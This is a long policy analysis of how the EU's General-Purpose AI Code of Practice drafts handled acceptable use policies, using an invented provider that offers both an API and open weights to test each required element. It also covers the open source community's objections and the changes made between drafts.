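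The usual formula, "this policy applies to all use of our models", would be wrong for Halden, because its policy binds API customers, who have accepted it, but not people who received the weights under Apache 2.0. An accurate clause would describe the policy as binding on API customers and as guidance for people who received the weights this way. Halden can write this clause even though it has no control over downloads. Without it, the recruitment firm could download the weights, find the prohibitions on Halden's website, and be unable to tell whether it had broken a contract.

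### Intended and acceptable uses

The third element, intended uses and users, should reflect what the provider built and tested the model to do. Halden might write that it designed the model for summarising and drafting business documents in English and German, for users able to check the results. The recruitment firm could then see that the intended uses do not include ranking people or reading Polish, which some applicants write in. It would learn nothing new from a description such as "a wide range of language tasks".

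Terms for general-purpose models tend to be vague because the models have no single purpose. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six services described its specific functions or said what it was suitable for, and that their terms contained only prohibitions. They argue that this matters under the AI Act because the division of duties between an AI system's provider and the organisation that deploys it depends partly on the system's "intended purpose".

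This element describes the model's intended uses but does not limit customers to them. A customer who uses Halden's model to write poetry departs from its intended use but does nothing wrong unless another clause forbids it. Levitina therefore expects too much when she writes that describing the intended uses ensures that people deploy the model only for them. Halden can offer the same description with either release.

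The fourth element is a list of acceptable uses. If Halden lists summarising, translation and drafting as allowed, a cautious customer may conclude that everything else is forbidden. Halden should therefore present these uses as examples and state that any other lawful use is allowed unless the policy prohibits it. For the model weights, a closed list would also contradict the licence, which allows any use.

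The reference to high-risk applications is the most valuable part of this element. A company that builds a high-risk system has to understand the model inside it, and the recruitment firm needs to know whether Halden has considered recruitment uses. Because the draft requires the policy to list high-risk uses only "if any", Halden could write "none". The firm could take this to mean that Halden forbids recruitment tools, that it has not tested the model for them, or that it never thought about them. It would be better for Halden to write that it has not evaluated the model for ranking applicants and that anyone who uses it this way must test it for discrimination first. API customers and downloaders need this information equally, and Halden can give it to both.

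The list has no category for uses that a provider allows only on certain conditions. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) separates permitted and prohibited uses from "restricted" ones, which need closer scrutiny, such as the developer's permission or a separate contract. The draft's entry on intended tasks mentions restricted tasks, but the appendix has only acceptable and unacceptable uses. Recruitment would fit in the restricted category. Halden could let API customers build recruitment tools only after they had sent it their test results. It could not set that condition for people who download the weights, because they already have permission.

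### Unacceptable uses

A list of forbidden uses warns users and gives the provider grounds to act against them. The most common fault is to forbid "harmful" or "offensive" content without defining it. Narrower bans can also create doubt about legitimate work. If Halden forbids hate speech, a newspaper that uses the model to find hateful comments on its website may wonder whether it has broken the rule. Klyman observes that such bans generally cover requests to generate the content, and that models will classify toxic text on request. A well-drafted policy would make explicit that users may classify such content.

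Another fault is to hold users responsible for things they do not control. All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules. None explained how users could do so, although the output also depends on the provider's training and on hidden instructions the provider adds to each request. Providers can avoid this by prohibiting what users do rather than what the model outputs. Halden could prohibit using the model to impersonate a real person for money, which covers what the user tries to do and what they do with the result. Under rules of this kind, a user who asks for a children's story and receives something obscene would not be in breach.

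Element 5 is the first that Halden cannot copy from one release to the other. Halden can tell an API customer "you may not use the model for impersonation", because the customer has agreed to the policy. The same sentence would mislead a downloader if it suggested that the licence contained such a limit. Halden can still advise downloaders against the use and point out that fraud is illegal whatever the licence permits. The recruitment firm would learn just as much about the risks from this version, but Halden would have no contractual claim against a fraudster who ignored it.

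### Security measures

The security element is loosely worded. It covers protocols that "users of the general-purpose AI systems" must follow, although the code is about models. In the example, Halden provides the model and the recruitment firm provides the system. Its users are personnel managers whom Halden has never met and cannot easily instruct.

If the element instead covers Halden's own customers, it guards against stolen keys. A thief can send requests at the customer's expense and under its name, which also defeats the monitoring and sanctions in the later elements. Levitina suggests access controls and encryption. Halden could be more concrete and require customers to keep keys out of published code, give each application its own key and report a leak within a day. Drafters often write "appropriate security measures" instead, so customers learn what counts as appropriate only after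 something has gone wrong. Some drafters also treat attempts to study the model as a security matter. Five of the six services in the study by Pandit and colleagues banned reverse engineering and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

The rules about keys make no sense for the weights. Someone who downloads the weights needs different information, such as how to check that the file is genuine and which other software the model should not be able to reach. The model documentation template proposed by Chae and colleagues includes a section on the particular risks of open weights, where developers would disclose whether fine-tuning (further training) can remove the model's safeguards and how much effort this takes. The recruitment firm would want to know this, because it plans to fine-tune the model on old applications and could weaken the safeguards by accident. Halden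 cannot make the firm follow security advice, but the advice may matter more for the firm than for API customers, since no filter on Halden's servers will catch the firm's mistakes.

### Monitoring and privacy

Users should know when a provider reads what they write, and companies that build on the model have to be able to inform their own users. The recruitment firm would be sending applicants' CVs to Halden's servers. It can't assess whether that is lawful until it knows what Halden stores, for how long, who can read it and whether Halden trains new models on it. Halden's clause might state that it keeps requests for thirty days, scans them automatically for signs of fraud and child abuse, lets trained staff read only the flagged requests, and doesn't use any requests to train models.

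Existing terms contain much less. All six services in the study by Pandit and colleagues disclosed that they filtered content automatically, but none explained how. Only three mentioned that people reviewed inputs and outputs. Providers have a reason to withhold the exact triggers of a filter, because publishing them helps people evade it, but that doesn't justify withholding how long they keep the data or who sees it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies separately on whether they disclose a policy for retaining and deleting data, an item that the appendix leaves out.

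The wording of this element assumes that the provider monitors use, since the policy must explain "why and how" it does so. Halden cannot monitor use of the weights, so its accurate answer would be that it does not. That answer would help the recruitment firm, which would know that applicants' data could stay on its own computers and that it would have to watch for misuse itself. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* similarly gives credit to developers that report not enforcing their policies. It is unclear whether Halden's answer would have met the first draft's requirement, but the second draft required an explanation only if the provider monitors use.

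The first draft acknowledged that open-weight models with systemic risk are difficult to monitor. It suggested that their providers might check whether users kept to the licence, look for evidence of how people used the model and study scientific analyses. It also sought suggestions on how such providers could monitor released models without major side effects for users. Its appendix nevertheless assumed that providers could monitor all models.

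### Warnings, suspension and termination

Elements 8 and 9 protect users as well as the public. Customers who know what leads to a warning and what leads to losing their account can correct mistakes in time, and published criteria make it harder for a provider to treat similar cases differently. Many providers instead reserve the right to close any account at any time. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* does not count one line to that effect as disclosing an enforcement process. To earn the point, a developer must make a reasonable attempt to explain how it identifies prohibited users and uses, what steps it takes against them and what procedures it follows.

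By this standard, the terms of late 2025 were still poor. All six services in the study by Pandit and colleagues could suspend or terminate users who broke the rules, but none explained which breaches led to which penalty. Anthropic could also degrade the service under its terms for Claude, but it did not explain what that involved.

Halden could grade its penalties, for example by warning a customer who posts unlabelled text, suspending one who continues, and immediately terminating an account used to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also have to decide what to do when a customer's own customer breaks the policy. If one personnel manager misuses the ranking tool, suspending the recruitment firm's account would cut off every employer that relies on it. A fair clause would give the firm a short time to block the manager before Halden suspended its account.

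Some breaches call for a different response. Klyman points out that a ban on self-harm content may be reasonable for people who spread it maliciously, but not for a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help. Closing that person's account would punish someone the rule ought to protect.

The ninth element also requires a "reference to applicable law and regulations for enforcement", which could mean the law that governs the contract, the laws that users must not break or the laws that limit what the provider may do to users. Levitina repeats the requirement without clarifying it. Five of the six services studied were also unclear, referring to applicable laws without identifying them. Halden should name the law that governs its contract and state which consumer rights the contract cannot remove.

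Neither element can be applied to the weights, because Halden has no accounts to suspend and the licence gives it no power to withdraw permission for misuse. Under Apache 2.0, a user can lose only the patent licence, which ends if they sue over patents in the work. Someone who uses Halden's model to run a romance scam remains licensed to use it, even though the scam is a crime.

Chae and colleagues have drafted a revision of Apache 2.0 that shows what changing this would require. It adds a use policy and lets the licensor terminate the licence for a material breach, after which the user must stop using and distributing the model. The revised grant still contains the word "irrevocable", which the new clause has to override, so a court might need to decide which prevails. The larger drawback is that the licence would no longer be open source. Halden would also still have to find the scammer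 and sue. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult and propose that hosting sites remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. That might work, but the decision would be the site's, so Halden could not promise removal in its own policy.

### Acknowledgement

The tenth element is the only one that a provider cannot complete alone, because a downstream provider must acknowledge the policy. The acknowledgement is evidence that the downstream provider knew the rules and, if it also agreed to comply, helps turn them into a contract.

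Halden can collect this evidence when a customer opens an API account. It should ask for a separate tick or signature, record the date and version of the policy, and ask again after important changes. Writing "by using this model you agree to our policy" at the foot of a web page is weaker. Chae and colleagues report that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms when users could reach them only through a link and had no real notice of them. European courts apply their own national contract law, but a provider anywhere will find it easier to rely on a recorded signature than on a footer.

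The first draft places this duty on downstream providers. Levitina describes it as a duty of users, and the second draft adopted her version. The difference affects how many people must acknowledge the policy. Under the first draft, the recruitment firm would acknowledge Halden's policy once. If "users" includes everyone who works with the finished tool, each personnel manager might have to acknowledge it too, despite never having heard of Halden.

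Halden could require visitors to tick an acknowledgement box before the download starts, and Chae and colleagues recommend such steps to make misuse a little harder. However, Apache 2.0 allows the first downloader to repost the weights on a site without a box, and later recipients would never see Halden's. Asking downloaders to confirm that they have read Halden's advice does not conflict with the licence. But if Halden gives the weights only to people who promise to obey its prohibitions, it adds restrictions that Apache 2.0 does not contain, and it can hardly describe the result as a plain Apache release.

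### Which elements need control over users

The example mostly supports dividing the list after the sixth element, with the first six as information that any provider can give and the last four as rules that need an account or a contract. Halden can truthfully describe the purpose, scope, intended uses and acceptable uses of both versions, and this information is useful to the recruitment firm whichever version it chooses. Suspension and termination do not apply to the weights.

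Some elements don't fit neatly into either group. The draft refers to "forbidden actions" and to security protocols that users "must follow". Taken literally, this wording presupposes a contract, so unacceptable uses and security measures work as information only if Halden rewrites its commands as advice. Monitoring requires technical access more than a contract, and a provider without access can still usefully say that it does not monitor. The reference to applicable law can also inform downloaders, since criminal law binds them with or without an account.

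The most important question for open providers is whether they can answer "none" or "not applicable". If they can, Halden can complete the whole list in an afternoon, and the firm will learn from those answers that nobody is supervising the weights. The first draft does not clearly allow this. On a strict reading of "at minimum", Halden would have to give up Apache 2.0 or publish rules about warnings and accounts that do not exist for half of its users. Publishing such rules could do harm, because a downstream provider that reads about monitoring and suspension may assume that Halden will catch abuses and do less to prevent them itself.

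The legislators chose to lighten the documentation duties of open providers, and a list of contents for a use policy is a poor place to reverse that choice. Someone worried about open weights might still welcome the pressure to give up Apache 2.0, because they think providers should not release models they keep no control over. That is a serious position, but it concerns whether to release weights at all.

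### What the list leaves out

The draft requires providers to explain how they punish users but not how users can challenge the punishment. It encourages complaint procedures for copyright holders who object to the use of their works in training, but not for users who lose an account. A false alarm from an automated filter could shut down the recruitment firm's product overnight. Pandit and colleagues found that the terms of four of the six services they studied offered some human involvement in decisions to suspend or terminate. A policy with sanctions should specify who reviews them, how quickly, and whether the service continues during the review. Halden would need an appeals clause only for its API, so the clause belongs with elements 8 and 9 and should apply whenever they do.

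The draft also does not address changes to the policy. It requires a working link to the current version, but no record of what changed or when. A firm that spent six months building a recruitment tool would want notice before Halden banned such tools. All six services studied gave users thirty days to accept new terms or leave, but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. For API customers, Halden should date each version, keep old versions available and announce changes in advance. Halden cannot add restrictions to weights that people have already downloaded under an irrevocable licence. But it may learn of new dangers and revise its advice, so downloaders would benefit from a version number and a place to check for updates.

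The list also lacks an exception for safety researchers, who risk losing their accounts when they test a model with forbidden requests. For models with systemic risk, the drafters included "assurances of non-retaliation against legitimate research activity" in their measure on independent testing. In an open question below it, they also raised safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who act in good faith. They did not carry the idea over to the appendix, so a provider could publish a valid policy that banned all such testing. Halden could add a short clause allowing good-faith testing by researchers who report what they find to a named contact. Wan and colleagues score companies on the related practice of disclosing a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers who download Halden's weights need no exception, because Apache 2.0 already lets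 them test the model in any lawful way.

All ten elements fit cases where a person makes a request and a model answers it. They fit AI agents less well, because agents use a model to take a series of actions, such as searching websites and sending emails, with little supervision. The drafters mentioned agentic systems in their opening principles as a possible reason for future measures, and listed autonomous agents among the actors that could drive a systemic risk, but neither passage concerns use policies. Suppose that the recruitment firm's agent, told to find out more about an applicant, collects private information from social media that nobody asked for. Halden's policy may forbid invasions of privacy, but it is unclear whether the firm, the personnel manager or anyone else has broken the rule. A policy for agents should state which actions need a person's approval and who is responsible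 for actions that no one requested. It should also cover agents that combine several models because, as Klyman notes, it is unclear how to combine the models' use policies when they differ. Providers have begun to address some of these issues. For example, Meta's policy for Llama 4 covers interaction with third-party tools.

Finally, nothing in the list requires downstream providers to pass the rules on. BigScience's licence for BLOOM obliged licensees to bind their own users, but under the draft the recruitment firm could acknowledge Halden's policy and never mention it to the employers who buy its tool. Halden can close this gap for its API by requiring the firm to include the main prohibitions in its contracts, but it cannot do this for the weights. The firm can still set its own rules, because Apache 2.0 lets people who modify a work attach different terms to their version. It also knows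 far better than Halden how an employer might misuse a ranking of job applicants.

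## Open providers' objections and the second draft, winter 2024–25

Under the first draft, a company like Halden could not sign the code without committing to the ten elements. Participants had two weeks to object, and the drafters received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Because the AI Office promised to keep survey responses confidential, the public record contains only what participants chose to release. It shows which arguments the drafters heard, but not how many of the 354 submissions included them.

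### The Open Source Initiative's case

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the Open Source Definition, joined the drafting process in 2024. After the third draft, it published a blog post titled *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*. The OSI found most of the code sensible and thought that AI systems meeting its own definition of open source already followed most of the rules, but it objected to the requirements that providers have an acceptable use policy and prohibit certain uses.

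It argued that both conflict with rule 6 of the Open Source Definition, "No Discrimination Against Fields of Endeavor", which names business and genetic research as examples of fields a licence may not exclude. A developer would therefore have to choose between following the code and being open source.

Rule 6 is about licences, so Halden can still impose a strict policy on its API customers or publish advice beside the weights. The conflict arises only if the policy binds people who download the weights. The drafters never specified that the policy had to be part of the licence, but some of the ten elements made little sense unless it was. For example, downstream providers had to agree to comply, and a provider had to explain when it would withdraw a user's privileges. The OSI was therefore right that a plain open-source release could not satisfy the list as worded.

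The OSI also feared that companies unsure whether they were complying with the law would avoid open-source models, which could delay or halt their use in Europe. It offered no evidence, and the worry seems misplaced because the documentation duty falls on the model's provider, not its customers. The recruitment firm in the earlier example has a better reason to avoid Halden's weights if it cannot find out what Halden tested them for.

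Its other main argument was that nobody can enforce such restrictions on an open model, since downstream users could remove them or simply ignore the policy. Whether users may remove them depends on the licence. Someone who redistributes BLOOM without its restrictions breaks BigScience's licence, whereas someone who deletes Halden's advice from an Apache release does nothing wrong. (Researchers have since measured how often restrictions survive redistribution.)

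The objection that people can ignore a rule is weaker, because it applies equally to the conditions that open-source licences do contain. Many require redistributors to credit the original authors, and some require them to share the source code of modified versions. But outsiders can often spot a missing credit in a published product, while a forbidden use of a model usually happens on a private computer. So the OSI's conclusion holds for most misuse of downloaded weights, though the reason is that the misuse is hard to see.

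Jordan, a policy employee at the Open Source Initiative, further argued in its forum discussion of the post that it makes no sense to copy restrictions that already exist in law into everyone's licences. This is persuasive for fraud, which is a crime whether or not Halden forbids it. But providers also forbid many lawful uses, such as political campaigning, and a contract lets a provider act against a customer without waiting for a prosecutor. Jordan accepted the second point for hosted models, saying that use policies make sense for AI sold as a service but are "pretty much unenforceable" when people run a model locally.

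### A request to recommend the elements

In response to the first draft, CDT Europe, a Brussels organisation that campaigns for human rights in technology policy, asked the drafters to clarify that open-source providers need not have a use policy. It also asked them to present the appendix as a list of "desirable rather than required attributes".

Like Klyman, CDT Europe read the Act as requiring providers to disclose the policy that applies to a model, if there is one. It supported this reading with the open-source exemption. The legislators praised licences that let people freely use a model and lightened the duties of providers that adopt them, so they can hardly have meant to make every provider restrict use. This argument is most useful for open models with systemic risk, because their providers are not exempt from the documentation duties. If those duties required a binding list of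 forbidden uses, these providers would have to give up the kind of licence that the Act encourages.

The organisation also had a practical concern that restrictions on use would make it harder for developers to combine work under different open-source licences. If a university built a tool from two models, one under a licence that forbids medical advice and the other under a licence that forbids surveillance, the tool's users would have to obey both restrictions, and a third component could add more. A standard list of prohibitions for all providers would reduce this problem, but the drafters had let each provider choose its own.

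CDT Europe noted one practical benefit of use-restricted licences, which is that a provider can ask a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub to take down a model that violates the licence. In its view, there had been no open policy debate about whether this benefit outweighs the loss of interoperability. Takedown requests avoid part of the OSI's objection, since the provider only needs to find a public copy of the model, not a private user. They do not help when someone uses a private copy to run a scam.

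CDT Europe's request went further than its heading suggested. CDT Europe wanted only open-source providers to be allowed to have no policy, but if the appendix described features as desirable rather than required, closed providers could leave them out too.

### Information for downstream providers

Other participants wanted more detail on use. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) recommended an explicit definition of acceptable use policies that covered all users of AI systems, and clear documentation of a model's main intended uses and high-risk applications. ACT (2024), an association of app developers, proposed that documentation for companies deploying a model should cover its intended uses, the groups of people it was suitable for, and whether the tool was meant to assist human workers or automate their work. ACT also worried about the burden on small companies and asked for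 ready-made templates.

Open weights do not meet this need. The OSI describes open-source AI systems as the most transparent by nature, but the recruitment firm could examine every parameter of Halden's model and still not know whether Halden had tested it on Polish CVs. For a tool that ranks job applicants, which groups the provider tested the model on matters at least as much as which uses it forbids.

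However, the need for information does not by itself justify requiring a use policy. The drafters' table already had a separate entry on intended, restricted and prohibited tasks, where a provider could give most of what ACT wanted. CDT Europe, too, opposed a mandatory policy but asked for more documentation. It objected that only authorities would receive details of a model's design, training and testing, and argued that downstream providers needed them to judge whether a model suited their purpose. It thought it even more important for downstream providers to know if a model's provider had done no testing. The second draft still reserved the test results for authorities.

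### Liability and identifiable companies

A second argument for written policies is that they offer legal protection. In her commentary on the first draft, Levitina called the policy an essential tool for businesses "to prevent misuse and protect against liability". Her article advertises legal services and does not explain how the protection works, but it could plausibly work in two ways.

A policy gives the provider a claim against a customer that breaks it. This works best against established companies. If the recruitment firm accepts Halden's API terms and then breaks them, Halden knows the firm's name and address and can sue it or close its account. Klyman observed that companies tend to comply with use-restricted licences because a breach carries legal risk. An anonymous scammer who downloads the weights has much less to fear, and under Apache 2.0 Halden would have no such claim even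 against a firm it could identify.

A policy may also help the provider defend itself. If someone misuses the model and a victim sues Halden, Halden can point out that it had warned against that use. This defence depends more on whether the warning was clear and easy to find than on whether it was a condition of the licence, so Halden could publish the same warning beside its Apache release.

Either benefit gives a provider a self-interested reason to write a policy. That weakens the case for requiring one, unless the policy also protects people outside the contract.

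### Advice outside the licence

Providers can give advice on use without making it a licence condition, which removes much of the conflict with rule 6. EleutherAI had already done this with GPT-NeoX 20B, whose users can ignore EleutherAI's advice and keep their rights under Apache 2.0. Among the published responses, CDT Europe's proposal came closest to this position, because its list would have been only a recommendation, leaving providers free to choose both the contents and the legal form of their policies.

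Advice won't stop someone who wants to cause harm, but an unenforceable licence condition is little better. A regulator that wants downstream providers to understand a model therefore loses almost nothing by letting open providers give advice instead of licence conditions, as long as it words the list to allow this.

### What changed between the drafts

The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, three weeks after the deadline for comments. The chairs warned that they had not reached everything and that an unchanged passage was not necessarily permanent. The changes to the text on use policies were:

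| Part of the text | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source exemption | Missing from the documentation measures | Stated in Commitment 1, except for models with systemic risk |
| Entry on use policies | Details based on "common practices"; a "valid" policy has the elements "at minimum"; a working link | The applicable policy with the "essential elements"; no link |
| Consistency with other documents | In the appendix | In the entry on intended tasks |
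| Help with all regulations on the downstream use | Signatories should commit to it | Removed |
| 1. Purpose | Why the policy exists | Unchanged |
| 2. Scope | People and resources covered | Unchanged |
| 3. Intended uses and users | "Primary" | "Main" |
| 4. Acceptable uses | Including any intended high-risk uses in Annex III | Including any intended high-risk uses under Article 6 and Annexes I and III |
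| 5. Unacceptable uses | Forbidden actions | Forbidden actions beyond those in Article 5 |
| 6. Security | Protocols for users of AI systems | Protocols for users of the model |
| 7. Monitoring | Why and how the provider monitors; effect on privacy | If the provider monitors: how, and the effect on privacy and business confidentiality |
| 8. Warnings and suspension | Processes and criteria | Unchanged |
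| 9. Termination | Criteria and applicable law | Unchanged |
| 10. Acknowledgement | By downstream providers | By users |

Several of these changes corrected mistakes. Model providers no longer had to help downstream providers comply with every law that applied to their particular use, and the security element now addressed people who use the model. The wider reference to high-risk uses included Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. A provider that intended its model for use in a regulated medical device would now have to list that use too.

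The drafters improved the monitoring provision by recognising that some providers do not monitor use and by adding protection for customers' business secrets. But a provider that did no monitoring could now leave the subject out, so a reader could not tell whether it had no monitoring or had forgotten to describe it. The drafters also deleted the word "why", although a customer deciding whether to send applicants' CVs to Halden's servers would want to know what Halden was looking for.

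Read strictly, the new wording on unacceptable uses required every policy to prohibit something beyond the AI practices that Article 5 of the Act already bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The drafters may have meant to save providers from copying the Article 5 list into their policies. In the entry on intended tasks, they asked for prohibited uses beyond Article 5 "if any", so a provider could answer that it had none, but they left "if any" out of the appendix.

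Moving the acknowledgement from downstream providers to users also made compliance harder for anyone who released weights, because no provider can reach everyone who uses a copy. Warnings and termination stayed on the list without any condition.

The AI Office's second draft made the list clearer and removed the doubt about whether its elements were required. Providers could say that they had no licence or did no monitoring, but they still had to have a policy. The draft also removed the link, so a provider could meet the commitment with a policy that the public never saw.

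### Measure 2.10

The second draft's copyright part also covered use policies. Measure 2.10 committed signatories to ban copyright-infringing uses of their model in a use policy, terms and conditions or a similar document. The ban was meant to reduce the risk that an AI system built on a generative model would produce infringing output. The drafters would judge compliance by whether such a document contained the ban.

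The measure developed from Sub-Measure 3.3 of the first draft, in which the AI Office encouraged signatories to contract only with customers who promised to prevent repeated output identical or recognisably similar to protected works. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

Sub-Measure 3.3 had met strong opposition. COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the survey response of an association for the public domain, called for its removal on four grounds:

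- The Act requires model providers to have a copyright policy, but says nothing there about downstream systems.
- Similar output is not always infringing output.
- Measures against similarity could block lawful uses such as parody, quotation and research.
- Open-source providers cannot pass copyright duties on to downstream users.

According to COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, representatives of several model providers and civil society groups raised the first point at a working group meeting. Participants also pointed out that open-source projects typically lack a stable group of maintainers to carry out long-term duties downstream.

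Measure 2.10 resolved the second and third objections fairly well. It banned infringing uses, not similar output as such, so a lawful parody would not break the rule. It also required no continuing work from open projects, since a single sentence was enough. But it did not resolve the other two objections. The Act's copyright duty still concerned the provider's own compliance, and the drafters still expected providers to impose a rule on users. They had also turned an encouragement into a commitment and removed the exemption for small companies. Halden, which could have ignored Sub-Measure 3.3, would have had to comply with Measure 2.10.

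It was unclear what compliance meant for Halden's weights. The measure concerned uses of the model, but a clause in Halden's API terms would not cover people who download it. Halden could post a notice beside the weights stating that infringing uses are prohibited. The notice would be true, because Apache 2.0 gives nobody permission to infringe other people's copyright. If the AI Office accepted the notice, Halden could sign the code and keep its licence.

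If the prohibition had to bind downloaders, Halden would have to add a restriction to the licence. This might not breach rule 6, since copyright infringement is hardly a field of endeavour like genetic research. But a user who infringed someone else's copyright would also break the contract with Halden, and might lose the right to use the model. The list of acceptable documents makes the lenient reading more natural, but an open-source developer had good reason to want that reading confirmed in writing.

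The burden fell mainly on open providers. All thirty policies in Klyman's survey already banned illegal content, so most companies with a policy would have had to add at most one specific sentence. A developer that released a model under a standard open-source licence, with no policy, would have had to write one solely to prohibit something.

### Who was still caught

The exemption in Commitment 1 and the lack of one in the copyright part produced this result for signatories with generative models:

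| Provider | Policy with the essential elements | Ban on copyright-infringing uses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model only | Required | Required |
| Open-weight model, use-restricted licence | Probably required | Required |
| Free and open-source licence, but monetised model | Probably required | Required |
| Free and open-source licence, exemption applies | Not required | Required |
| Free and open-source licence, systemic risk | Required | Required |

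The last group was likely to be small, because the drafters assumed there would be few models with systemic risk. The list also made least sense for this group, because these providers had to set out how they would warn users and close accounts, although their licence gave them no such power. The drafters accepted in their opening principles that commitments might need adapting for providers that had released their weights, since those providers have different tools for reducing systemic risk, but they did not apply this to the appendix.

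Use-restricted licences were harder to classify. CDT Europe had asked the drafters to explain whether a licence with RAIL-style restrictions could count as free and open-source under the Act, and warned that the answer would affect whether such licences became common. The second draft repeated the wording of Article 53(2) without explaining it. If these licences did not qualify, a developer that had listed forbidden uses out of caution would have to give the AI Office the other elements of an acceptable use policy as well, while a developer that had added no restrictions would not have to provide a policy.

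Halden's own position was uncertain for another reason. It published its weights under Apache 2.0 but sold access to the same model through its API. Osborne explains that a provider that monetises a model loses the exemption. In the winter of 2024–25, it was unclear whether a provider lost it by charging for hosting when the weights were also free to download.

Companies that modify a model could become providers too. The draft limited their duties to the modification, and the drafters expected the AI Office to clarify the matter. Without that clarification, the recruitment firm could not know whether fine-tuning Halden's model would require it to write a use policy, or how a policy could apply to the fine-tuning alone.

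### Why the OSI saw no improvement

The OSI reports that it raised its concerns in the first round, saw no improvement in the second draft, and then wrote to the chairs with "like-minded organizations". It does not name these organisations, date the letter or reproduce it, so the exact demands are unclear. From the order of events, the letter was sent between the release of the second draft on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025.

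Taken literally, the OSI's verdict is wrong, because Commitment 1 now exempted qualifying open-source models from the duty to supply a policy. The drafters had intended something like this from the start. The announcement *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* had promised "notable exemptions for providers of open-source models", which supports the view that the lack of exemptions in the first draft's documentation measures was an oversight. The OSI probably noticed the change, since Jordan, who had previously worked for the EU, claimed responsibility for creating an exemption for open-source AI in the Act.

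Measure 2.10 is a better explanation. The OSI had objected to both mandatory policies and mandatory prohibitions. The second draft dropped the policy requirement for most open-source providers, but it worded the required prohibitions more firmly and applied them to all open-source providers. An organisation that defends the freedom to use software for any purpose could reasonably see this as no improvement, or even a step backwards. When the OSI welcomed the third draft, it praised the exemption of open-source AI from "prohibiting certain downstream uses" separately from the change to use policies, which fits this explanation.

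The remaining demands on open models with systemic risk may have contributed, as may the purpose of the blog post, which was to tell supporters how the OSI had fixed the code and to ask for donations. The OSI's account would have been less impressive if it had said that the drafters had already granted half of the request in December.

The drafters were still asking whom the documentation rules should cover. In the survey form in COMMUNIA's *WG 1* (2025), they invited comments on the entry for use policies and asked whether the documentation measure should distinguish between release strategies, business models and company sizes. COMMUNIA left both questions unanswered. The drafters discussed transparency and copyright at separate meetings, on 14 and 17 January 2025, which may help to explain how one part of the code could exempt a provider from having a use policy while the other required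 it to have a document containing a prohibition.

The drafters could have chosen a narrower solution, keeping the list for hosted models, where providers can enforce it, and exempting open-source models from both demands. Jordan wrote that the OSI would have been happy with an exemption for open source alone. In the same forum discussion, a critic called Mark objected that such an exemption would encourage "open-washing", in which companies present restricted models as open to escape regulation. But he also thought that large closed providers would be delighted if policies became optional for everyone, the option the drafters chose in March 2025.

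## The third draft and the final code, March to July 2025

The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft and published the third on 11 March 2025. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describe their main aims as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text. They also needed to persuade providers to sign, since a number of large ones had said they would not sign the previous version, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The drafters dropped both the key performance indicators, which they had meant to use to track compliance, and the appendix on acceptable use policies.

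### One field in a form

Oliver and Bommasani, who wrote the transparency section of the third draft, replaced the second draft's table with a Model Documentation Form, in which signatories record the required information in one place. Under the heading "Use", a provider links to the applicable acceptable use policy, attaches a copy, or indicates that none exists. The transparency section does not define an acceptable use policy or list what one should contain.

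The third answer, "none exists", meant that signatories did not need a policy. A company selling access to a hosted model could meet its commitment with no policy, or with a policy of one sentence. The change made no difference to open providers that met the conditions of Article 53(2), because they did not have to fill in the form. It helped open providers outside the exemption, especially those whose models carry systemic risk, because they could now keep a plain open-source licence without adding a use policy.

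The form has a single policy field for each model, which would be awkward for a company like Halden, the invented provider that sells API access to its model and also posts the weights under Apache 2.0. If Halden had to complete the form, it would naturally link to its API policy. A recruitment firm that had downloaded the weights might then think the policy bound it too. Halden could prevent this by adding a sentence saying the policy covers only the API, but nothing in the form prompts it to do so.

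Whether a provider links to its policy or attaches a copy also matters, because the third draft committed signatories to keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after they withdrew the model from the market. A provider that attached a copy to each version would build up a record of how its policy had changed, which none of the ten elements required. If the provider entered a link instead, it could rewrite the linked page without changing the documentation, and the old versions would not show what the policy used to say.

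### Intended uses, prohibited uses or "N/A"

In the next field, "Intended uses", a provider describes either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits beyond those already illegal. The recommended length is 200 words. Under the second draft, a provider was to describe both and list the types of high-risk AI system into which the model could be integrated.

The answer is much less useful when a provider needs to give only one of the two. If Halden writes that it built the model for summarising and drafting documents, the recruitment firm cannot tell whether Halden forbids ranking job applicants. The firm learns nothing about what Halden designed the model to do if Halden only lists fraud and impersonation as prohibited. Another field covers the types of AI system that can include the model, or alternatively those that should not. Its examples include decision support systems,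 which would describe the firm's tool, but the field no longer mentions high-risk systems. Halden could enter "decision support systems" without having considered recruitment.

A provider may also enter "N/A" under intended uses if specifying intended or prohibited uses is incompatible with the nature of its licence. This makes sense for prohibited uses, since a provider that lets people use its model for any purpose has none to list. It makes less sense for intended uses, because describing what a model is for doesn't restrict anyone. EleutherAI published such a description for GPT-NeoX 20B, which it released under Apache 2.0. On a strict reading, an open provider could hardly ever enter "N/A", because it could always describe its intentions. Providers will probably adopt a looser reading, which excuses them from giving information they could write down in a few minutes.

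The looser reading also fits the Act badly. Annexes XI and XII both require a description of the tasks the model is intended to perform, as the second draft's table made clear. A provider that enters "N/A", or lists only prohibited uses, has arguably left out something the Act requires. The drafters may have been so anxious not to force restrictions on open models that they made a harmless description of intended tasks optional too. They did not offer "N/A" in the field on types of AI system, so an open provider that has to complete the form must still give some guidance there.

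### The final transparency chapter

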